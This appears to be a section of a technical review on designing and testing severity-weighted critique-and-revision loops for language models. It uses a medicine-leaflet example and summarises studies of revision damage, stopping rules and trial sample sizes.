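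Severity can also determine how much work a program does before it changes anything. *PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews and revises computer science papers before submission. Three models read the whole paper and report its weaknesses. A program merges the reports into a permanent list, then handles each issue in one of two ways.

Mechanical and minor issues go to an inexpensive polishing step. Disputable major issues go to a trial, where one model defends the paper using evidence from anywhere in it. A jury of models, which sees only the relevant passages, then votes on the criticism. The program counts the votes and can call a larger jury if too few members agree.

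Each issue ends with one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | What the system does | Leaflet example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Drops the issue | The storage temperature is missing |
| Valid and fixable | Drafts a correction | The dose is wrong |
| Needs the author | Leaves the text alone and refers the issue to a person | The leaflet gives two different doses |

The third outcome matters because a reviser that has to fix every valid issue may invent something. It can't supply a missing experiment by rewording the paper, or determine which of two conflicting doses in a leaflet is right.

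Before any revision, the program records the paper's main claims, which no edit may silently change. Every proposed edit must then pass checks that it stays within the intended passage, keeps cross-references intact and doesn't break the document. The program also checks riskier edits for changes of meaning, and it logs all edits so that it can reverse them.

A builder has to adapt the record of claims for summaries. PaperJury takes the claims from the draft, because the author is the authority on what the paper claims. Doing the same with Draft A would protect the error "twice a day", so the protected facts should come from the leaflet.

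Wang and colleagues tested PaperJury on twelve papers, four each from computer vision, language processing and machine learning. Experts listed the major issues in each paper and later judged samples of the systems' decisions and edits without seeing the verdicts. The F1 score combines the share of the major issues a system reported that matched the experts' list with the share of the list that the system found.

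| System | F1 for major issues | Verdicts the experts agreed with | Unsafe edits | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with no list of issues | | | 61 of 254 (24.0%) | 0.31 |
| Exhaustive critic, no revision | .459 | | | 8.37 |
| Loop in which a model judges and decides when to stop | .519 | 68.1% | 19 of 172 (11.0%) | 2.06 |
| PaperJury | .656 | 88.7% | 4 of 161 (2.5%) | 2.47 |

PaperJury blocked 17% of its own proposed edits, compared with about 3% for the model-run loop. Its F1 score was also higher than every competitor's on all twelve papers. The exhaustive critic found more of the issues the experts had listed (72% against 64%), but only about a third of the issues it reported were on that list.

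The researchers then removed one part at a time on six of the papers.

| Part removed | Verdicts the experts agreed with | Unsafe edits | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 2.9% | 2.43 |
| Separate paths for issues | 80.6% | 4.7% | 3.49 |
| Trial | 72.8% | 5.2% | 2.18 |
| Protected claims | 85.7% | 11.2% | 2.37 |
| Checks on edits | 85.9% | 18.1% | 1.94 |

Without separate paths, the system took over an hour longer per paper and its verdicts got worse. This is fairly direct evidence for treating minor and major issues differently, but the path also depends on how disputable an issue is, and the sample was only six papers. The trial added only about 15 minutes per paper and improved the verdicts most. Protecting the claims and checking the edits did the most to prevent damage. The experts judged individual edits, not whether the revised papers were better overall, so the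 evidence that PaperJury makes revision safer is stronger than the evidence that it produces better papers.

### When to stop

The simplest way to make stopping depend on severity is to decide which kinds of feedback can force another round. *CAF-Gen*, which builds structured representations of arguments, labels each point of feedback as an error, a warning, a suggestion, information or acceptance. Errors and warnings send the work back, but suggestions do not. This distinction is meant to keep the reviewer from rejecting valid work over a difference in style.

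The system processed 402 essays in an average of 2.35 rounds each. The researchers compared the first and final versions of ten corrected essays and judged the final one better every time, but they knew which was which. They also didn't test a version of the system in which suggestions could force another round, so it isn't clear how much the distinction helped.

*Adversarial Review* (2026), a procedure for reviewing code, takes the opposite approach and ends its loop only when the reviewer finds no flaws on a first reading and a second model agrees immediately. This sets a high standard if the reviewer is reliable, but a fussy reviewer can keep the loop going over trivia. Judges vary a good deal in how fussy they are. When Wang and Wu asked seven models whether the same 4,031 revised translations still contained errors, one model flagged 31.8% of them and two flagged 5.1%.

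A loop can reach a target average by improving the wrong things. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds of revision while the wording improves. The table compares a target mean of 7 with a rule based on unresolved serious issues.

| Draft after a revision | Fact, style and general scores | Mean | Target mean of 7 | Rule based on serious issues |
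|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better style, dose still wrong | 4, 10, 9 | 7.67 | Stop | Revise |
| Correct dose, five minor faults | 9, 5, 6 | 6.67 | Revise | One style pass, then stop |
| Dose illegible in the scanned leaflet | 7, 8, 8 | 7.67 | Stop | Ask a pharmacist |

For the leaflet loop, the full rule could be:

1. If the fact judge has not returned a result for the current draft, run it again.
2. If there is a confirmed serious issue that the reviser can fix, revise the draft.
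3. If a serious issue remains unsettled after a check, or has survived two attempts to fix it, send the draft to a pharmacist.
4. If no serious issue is open, run one style pass and repeat the fact check. Keep the new draft if it passes, or go back to the previous one if it doesn't, and stop.

An ordinary program should apply this rule to the list of issues, as PaperJury's does, because a model asked whether its own work is finished may simply agree. An issue should stay open if the program blocks the edit meant to fix it. PaperJury blocked 33 of its 194 proposed edits, and its loop would have stopped too early if it had counted the issues behind those edits as closed.

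EquiReview-R, a system that checks and revises reviews of papers, stops only if no concern with serious consequences is unresolved. It also considers how complete the evidence is and how much the judges disagree. Zhang and colleagues wanted no more than 10% of the stopped papers to have a missed major concern. The measured rate was 5.6%, with an upper limit of 9.9% after allowing for chance, just within the target. Stopping on every paper would have raised the upper limit to 16.4%. A rule based only on the length of the review also missed the target, at 13.2%, so a short list of issues is not a safe reason to stop.

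Even with a good rule, a loop needs a maximum number of rounds. Chang and colleagues found that most of the improvement in Chinese grammar correction came in the first few rounds. Over six rounds, the weaker Qwen2.5 rose from 39.0 to 46.3 on their accuracy measure. A model trained for the task gained about two points from the first critique and then fluctuated. The number of rounds that help also depends on the task. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, some models kept getting closer to an exact word count until nearly the eighth round, but most of the gains on tasks about particular words came early.

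Correcting a dose takes one small edit, so three or four rounds should be enough for the leaflet. If only minor faults remain when the loop reaches its limit, it can accept the draft. If the dose is still wrong or in doubt, the draft should go to the pharmacist with the unresolved dose marked, whatever the draft's average score.

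## Testing whether severity weighting improves the result

Support for severity weighting in a revision loop comes mostly from arithmetic and from experiments with related methods. As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have given a reviser the same critiques with and without severity weighting and then counted the serious errors left in the text. A builder can run such a trial on their own drafts.

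### Changing only the rule

The builder runs the panel once on a fixed set of drafts, merges and checks the issues, and saves a list of them for each draft. A program then turns each list into several sets of instructions, one for each aggregation rule. The same reviser, with the same prompt and settings, revises each draft once with each set.

| Rule | Instructions for Draft A |
|---|---|
| Unordered | Repeated word, dose, sentence 4 (random order, no severity labels) |
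| Averaged | Sentence 4, dose, repeated word (ordered by the judges' mean rating of importance) |
| Weighted | Dose (critical), sentence 4 (minor), repeated word (minor) |
| Veto | Dose only, because it blocks the draft |

For the averaged list, suppose each judge rates the importance of its own issues out of 10, and an issue it didn't report counts as 0. Only the fact judge reports the dose, and its rating of 10 gives a mean of 3.3. The other two judges give sentence 4, the long sentence, a 6 and a 5, for a mean of 3.7, so it ranks above the dose.

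The reviser has to stay the same with and without severity weighting, because changing it can affect the result more than the weighting is likely to. When Jiang and colleagues gave identical drafts to pairs of models, success rates on drafts that had failed at first differed by 45 to 77 percentage points within each pair. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) shows how to vary only the feedback. A model received the same failing programs with either the failed test case or the general rule that the program broke. It repaired more programs when given the rule.

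Two of the rules in the table need an extra control. The veto sends one issue where the others send three, so it might do better only because its list is shorter. Sending one issue chosen at random would test that. The weighted list differs from the unordered one in both its labels and its order, so a version with labels in random order would separate the two. (The MAATS experiments never varied the order.)

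An aggregation rule affects both the revision instructions and which drafts the loop accepts, but a single revision tests only the instructions. The builder can test acceptance by applying each rule to the saved scores and counting the accepted drafts that contain a serious error. Testing the whole loop takes a separate experiment, because the rules lead to different drafts after the first round and the panel has to critique the new drafts.

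### What to measure

Four results matter, and the builder should report them separately so that better style can't hide a new error.

| Result | Leaflet example |
|---|---|
| Serious errors left | "Twice a day" is still there |
| Serious errors introduced | "Do not take with alcohol" loses its "not" |
| Sound passages broken | A clear sentence about side effects becomes hard to follow |
| Style | Readers prefer one revision without knowing which rule produced it |

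Judges on the panel shouldn't score the revisions, since the reviser has just followed their advice. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), repeated revision substantially raised a model judge's scores for patent drafts, but how reliable the judge was when checked against a patent attorney depended strongly on which quality it was assessing. For the leaflet, a pharmacist could check the medical content, an ordinary program could check the numbers, and readers could compare the style.

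Damage from revision is hard to label consistently. *Return or Revise?* (2026) sorts revised answers into preserved, repaired, harmed and unrecovered. Two judges agreed on about 95% of cases, but the second confirmed only about 86% of the harms the first reported. In most of the disputed cases, the second judge thought the original answer was already wrong. So a second person should check each reported harm against the original draft as well as the revision.

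The builder should also record whether the reviser acted on each instruction. If the reviser ignores the instruction about the dose under every rule, the trial will show no difference between the rules, even if one produces a much better list. *Feedback Friction* (2025) used a model to classify the errors that Claude 3.7 failed to correct over several rounds of feedback. Resistance to the feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task, and the rest came from poor feedback or other problems. Newer models may resist less.

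### How many drafts the test needs

Suppose 10% of drafts still contain a serious error after revision with the unordered list, and the builder hopes that weighting will reduce this to 5%. With separate drafts for each rule, the usual approximation is

drafts per rule = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Here the result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 drafts per rule.

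| Error rate with the old rule | Error rate with the new rule | Drafts per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

Comparing three rules with the unordered list creates three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the number of drafts needed from about 430 to about 580.

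The comparison usually needs fewer drafts if each one is revised under both rules, because only drafts with different outcomes count towards it. Suppose 7% of drafts keep a serious error only with the unordered list, and 2% keep one only with the weighted list. The difference is still five points, but about 280 drafts, each revised twice, are enough. The standard analysis is McNemar's test, which Jiang and colleagues used on 240 cases. Pairing would save nothing if the two outcomes for a draft were unrelated.

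Revising one draft many times shows how much the reviser's output varies, but gives little evidence of how the rule works on other texts, so it can't replace testing on more drafts. If the builder's own drafts contain too few serious errors, the builder can plant some, as in the calibration set, but the result then applies only to errors like the planted ones.

### The closest published trial

The nearest thing to this comparison comes from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*. In their system, RoundtableReview, one model plays six reviewers who comment on a research paper, criticise each other's comments and vote on which to keep. A comment survives only if this total is above zero:

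total = sum over the other reviewers of (authority × relevance × vote)

Each vote is +1 or −1, multiplied by the expert's authority and relevance. The academic expert has an authority of 1.5 and a relevance of 1.2, so its vote has a weight of 1.8. The technical expert, which checks soundness and feasibility, has an authority of 1.1 and a relevance of 0.9, so its vote has a weight of 0.99. A control version gave every vote the same weight.

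Two writing systems each drafted the same 40 papers and revised them using the surviving comments. Three models then compared each revised paper with its first draft. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Writing system | Revision preferred: weighted votes | Revision preferred: equal votes | Comments per paper: weighted votes | Comments per paper: equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
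| PaperOrchestra | 87.5% to 90% | 52.5% to 55% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| ARIS | 92.5% to 97.5% | 95% to 100% | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Weighting seemed to help a lot with PaperOrchestra and not at all with ARIS. The ARIS results don't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that direct comparisons between the revised papers show consistent benefits from weighting. With ARIS, the three models preferred the equal-vote version on scientific depth for 60% to 72.5% of the papers and the weighted version for 2.5% to 7.5%. In both systems, the version that sent the reviser more comments did at least as well, so the number of comments may explain much of the difference.

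The trial also provides little evidence about severity, because the weights depend on who is voting and the type of document. A lone objection from the technical expert counts for little, however much harm the comment might do. The chair, who writes the final list, also has instructions to rank comments by their impact, presumably in both versions. And 40 papers are too few to study rare errors. By the formula above, detecting a fall in serious errors from 10% to zero would take roughly 70 drafts per rule.

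Other studies come less close to making the comparison a builder needs. PaperJury handled minor and major issues separately, but the handling also depended on how disputable an issue was. Nobody revised the papers that EquiReview-R reviewed, and the study that found no consistent benefit from changing rubric weights compared finished responses. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) ranked groups of comments on 20 computer architecture papers by importance and by how many reviewers raised them. Authors reading from the top would reach the concerns shared by human reviewers sooner than in a random order. This helps people who read only part of the list, but a model reads all of it.

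### Whether critiques help at all

Severity weighting can help only if the critiques themselves help, and the evidence on whether they do has changed. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from critiques on the JETTS benchmark. Six judge models wrote critiques of answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. The model that wrote an answer could revise it up to nine times, and the judge then chose the best version.

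JETTS compares the result with two alternatives: keeping the first answer, and having the judge choose the best of ten separately written answers. The score is

min(result / first answer, result / best of ten)

A score above 1 means revision did better than both alternatives. The six judges' averages ranged from 0.94 to 0.996, and none exceeded 1 on any of the three kinds of task. Revision can improve the first answer and still score below 1, but the standard is fair because a builder could use a similar number of calls to write ten drafts and choose the best.

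The researchers also read more than 100 revisions and found two common problems with the critiques. Judges gave high scores to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, and they criticised trivial points of style in correct answers, which sometimes led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Severity labels might let a program filter out the trivial criticisms, but they can't help with a mistake that no judge reports.

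The judges in JETTS had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, from September 2026, reports more encouraging results, with gains of 1.1 to 22.8 points. Zhang and colleagues tested two small revisers, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, with either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge.

The experiment kept the scoring fairly independent. The judge had access to the scoring criteria when choosing which kind of improvement to request, but not when writing the advice, and the reviser never had access to them. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every answer before and after revision. This scorer comes from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, but the Qwen judge produced the larger gains, so family favouritism doesn't explain the result.

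These gains are measured against the first answer, which is an easier comparison than the one in JETTS. The same study also had judges choose among separately written answers, which raised the score over a single answer by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with 40. A builder should therefore compare revision with choosing among several drafts, using the same amount of compute for each. Zhang and colleagues didn't test severity weighting, and their final score was a weighted sum over all the criteria, so a higher average doesn't show that serious errors became rarer.

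A critique that looks good may not lead to a good revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained some critics to write critiques that another model preferred, and others to write critiques that led to better revisions. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, GPT-4 preferred the revised response to the original 75.8% of the time before training, 72.9% after training for preferred critiques and 84.3% after training for better revisions, counting each tie as half. Asking people which of two severity-ranked lists looks better is therefore a weak test of the ranking.

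### Damage from following feedback

A reviser can do what it is told and still make a text worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each report had a list of points that it should cover. Simulated users asked the agent to add or correct one such point, asked for a change of format, or simply told it to reflect and revise. The researchers then calculated

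incorporation rate = requested points fully covered after revision / requested points

break rate = covered points whose score fell after revision / points covered before

| Agent | Requested points incorporated | Break rate: request about content | Break rate: request about format | Break rate: general reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
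| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, the agents damaged 16% to 28% of the points they had already covered. Requests about one point did the most damage, and every agent's report except DR Tulu's covered less overall afterwards. When users asked OpenAI's agent to change the format, the share of its cited claims supported by the sources fell by 8.8 to 19.9 percentage points across the three question sets. More detailed prompts and a separate revising agent did not solve the problem.

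Some of the measured damage may come from the scoring, because a model scored each report and the break rate counts only scores that fall, so random variation between readings raises it. The results also come from 2025 agents and may not hold for newer ones. Still, they suggest that a low-priority request for bullet points could lead a reviser to drop a warning, which is a reason to hold back minor issues. But requests about content also caused damage, so a shorter list of more serious issues still carries risk. A trial that counts only corrected doses would miss the damage from both kinds of request.

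### Feedback on several criteria at once

Combining feedback on several qualities can also make it vaguer. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, studied this while trying to improve the instructions for a judge that scores news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. One model criticised the judge's scores, a second turned the criticism into advice, and a third rewrote the instructions. (The "gradients" of the title are these pieces of written advice.)

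The second model's advice scored 9.0 out of 10 for focus on a given criterion when the model handled one criterion at a time, but only 3.7 when it handled all four together. The third model followed the advice closely in both cases, so the loss of focus came from the advice.

A second experiment combined the best separately written instructions for each criterion into one prompt. The table shows the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores.

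| Instructions | Average of four criteria | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original generic prompt | .284 | .256 |
| A separate prompt for each criterion | .305 | .363 |
| The best instructions combined in one prompt | .220 | .105 |

In this dataset, consistency means that the summary's facts match the article. It improved the most when it had its own prompt, but fell far below its starting point in the combined prompt.

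The experiment involved rewriting a judge's instructions, and nobody has shown that a reviser has the same trouble with a mixed list of critiques. Most attempts to improve the prompt also failed, even some that kept the criteria separate. But the results do favour separate calls for the fact judge and the style judge, and they are a reason to include a staged loop in the trial, correcting the dose in the first pass and style in the second. In a related finding by Zhang and colleagues, checking all of an answer's criteria in one call lowered a judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings.

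A critique needs to help the writer fix the most serious problem as well as identify it. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to give feedback on short stories, rewarding three qualities equally: priority (identifying the story's biggest problem), specificity (fitting only that story) and actionability (improving the story if the writer follows the advice). Rewarding priority alone raised the priority score, but the feedback ranked last for constructiveness. Of the three qualities, actionability contributed most.

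Part of the reason may be that priority was the hardest quality to measure. Scores from the model that supplied the priority reward correlated with human ratings at .54, compared with .65 for actionability and .87 for specificity. The study also assessed only the feedback, not whether it led to better stories. It suggests that "The dosing advice is the most serious problem" would be a poor instruction for revising the leaflet, even though it ranks the issues correctly, because the reviser also needs to know which sentence is wrong and what the correct dose is.

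### Setting a price on both kinds of mistake

A trial may find that one rule corrects more errors and another does less damage. A team can decide in advance how to weigh these results, using a formula from Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*:

expected cost = (cost of breaking × false reversal rate + cost of missing × missed correction rate) / 2

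A false reversal happens when mistaken criticism leads a model to break something that was right. A missed correction happens when valid criticism leaves a fault in place. Dividing by two treats mistaken and valid criticism as equally common. If a share m of the criticism is mistaken, the formula becomes

expected cost = m × cost of breaking × false reversal rate + (1 − m) × cost of missing × missed correction rate

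In an invented example, a cautious loop has a false reversal rate of 5% and misses 30% of corrections, while an eager loop has a false reversal rate of 20% and misses 10%. The penalties in the table are in points, and the style example assumes that a needless edit could change the meaning.

| Kind of issue | Cost of breaking | Cost of missing | Share of critiques mistaken | Expected cost: cautious loop | Expected cost: eager loop |
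|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 25 | 25 | 50% | 4.38 | 3.75 |
| Dose | 25 | 25 | 82% | 2.38 | 4.55 |
| Style | 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.55 |

For doses, the eager loop is better if fewer than about 57% of the critiques are mistaken, and the cautious loop is better if more are. In Wang's pilot, 82% of the high-severity flags were mistaken, which favors the cautious loop. So a team needs to know how often its judges are wrong before it can choose a loop, even if everyone agrees on how bad a wrong dose is.

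Bui also tested a way to reduce false reversals without making models ignore valid criticism. Before reading any feedback, the model writes down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence. In one test of reviewing code changes, the false reversal rates of five Gemini models fell from between 8.9% and 28.4% to under 0.3%. Writing the same record after reading the criticism helped very little, and telling a model to stand firm made it reject valid hints. In a small test with professional reports, false reversals fell for four of the models but rose from 0% to 6.7% for Gemini 4.0 Argon.

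In the leaflet loop, the reviser could compare the draft with the leaflet before it sees any critiques. For Draft A, it might record that the storage temperature in sentence 6 matches the leaflet and that it hasn't yet checked the dose.
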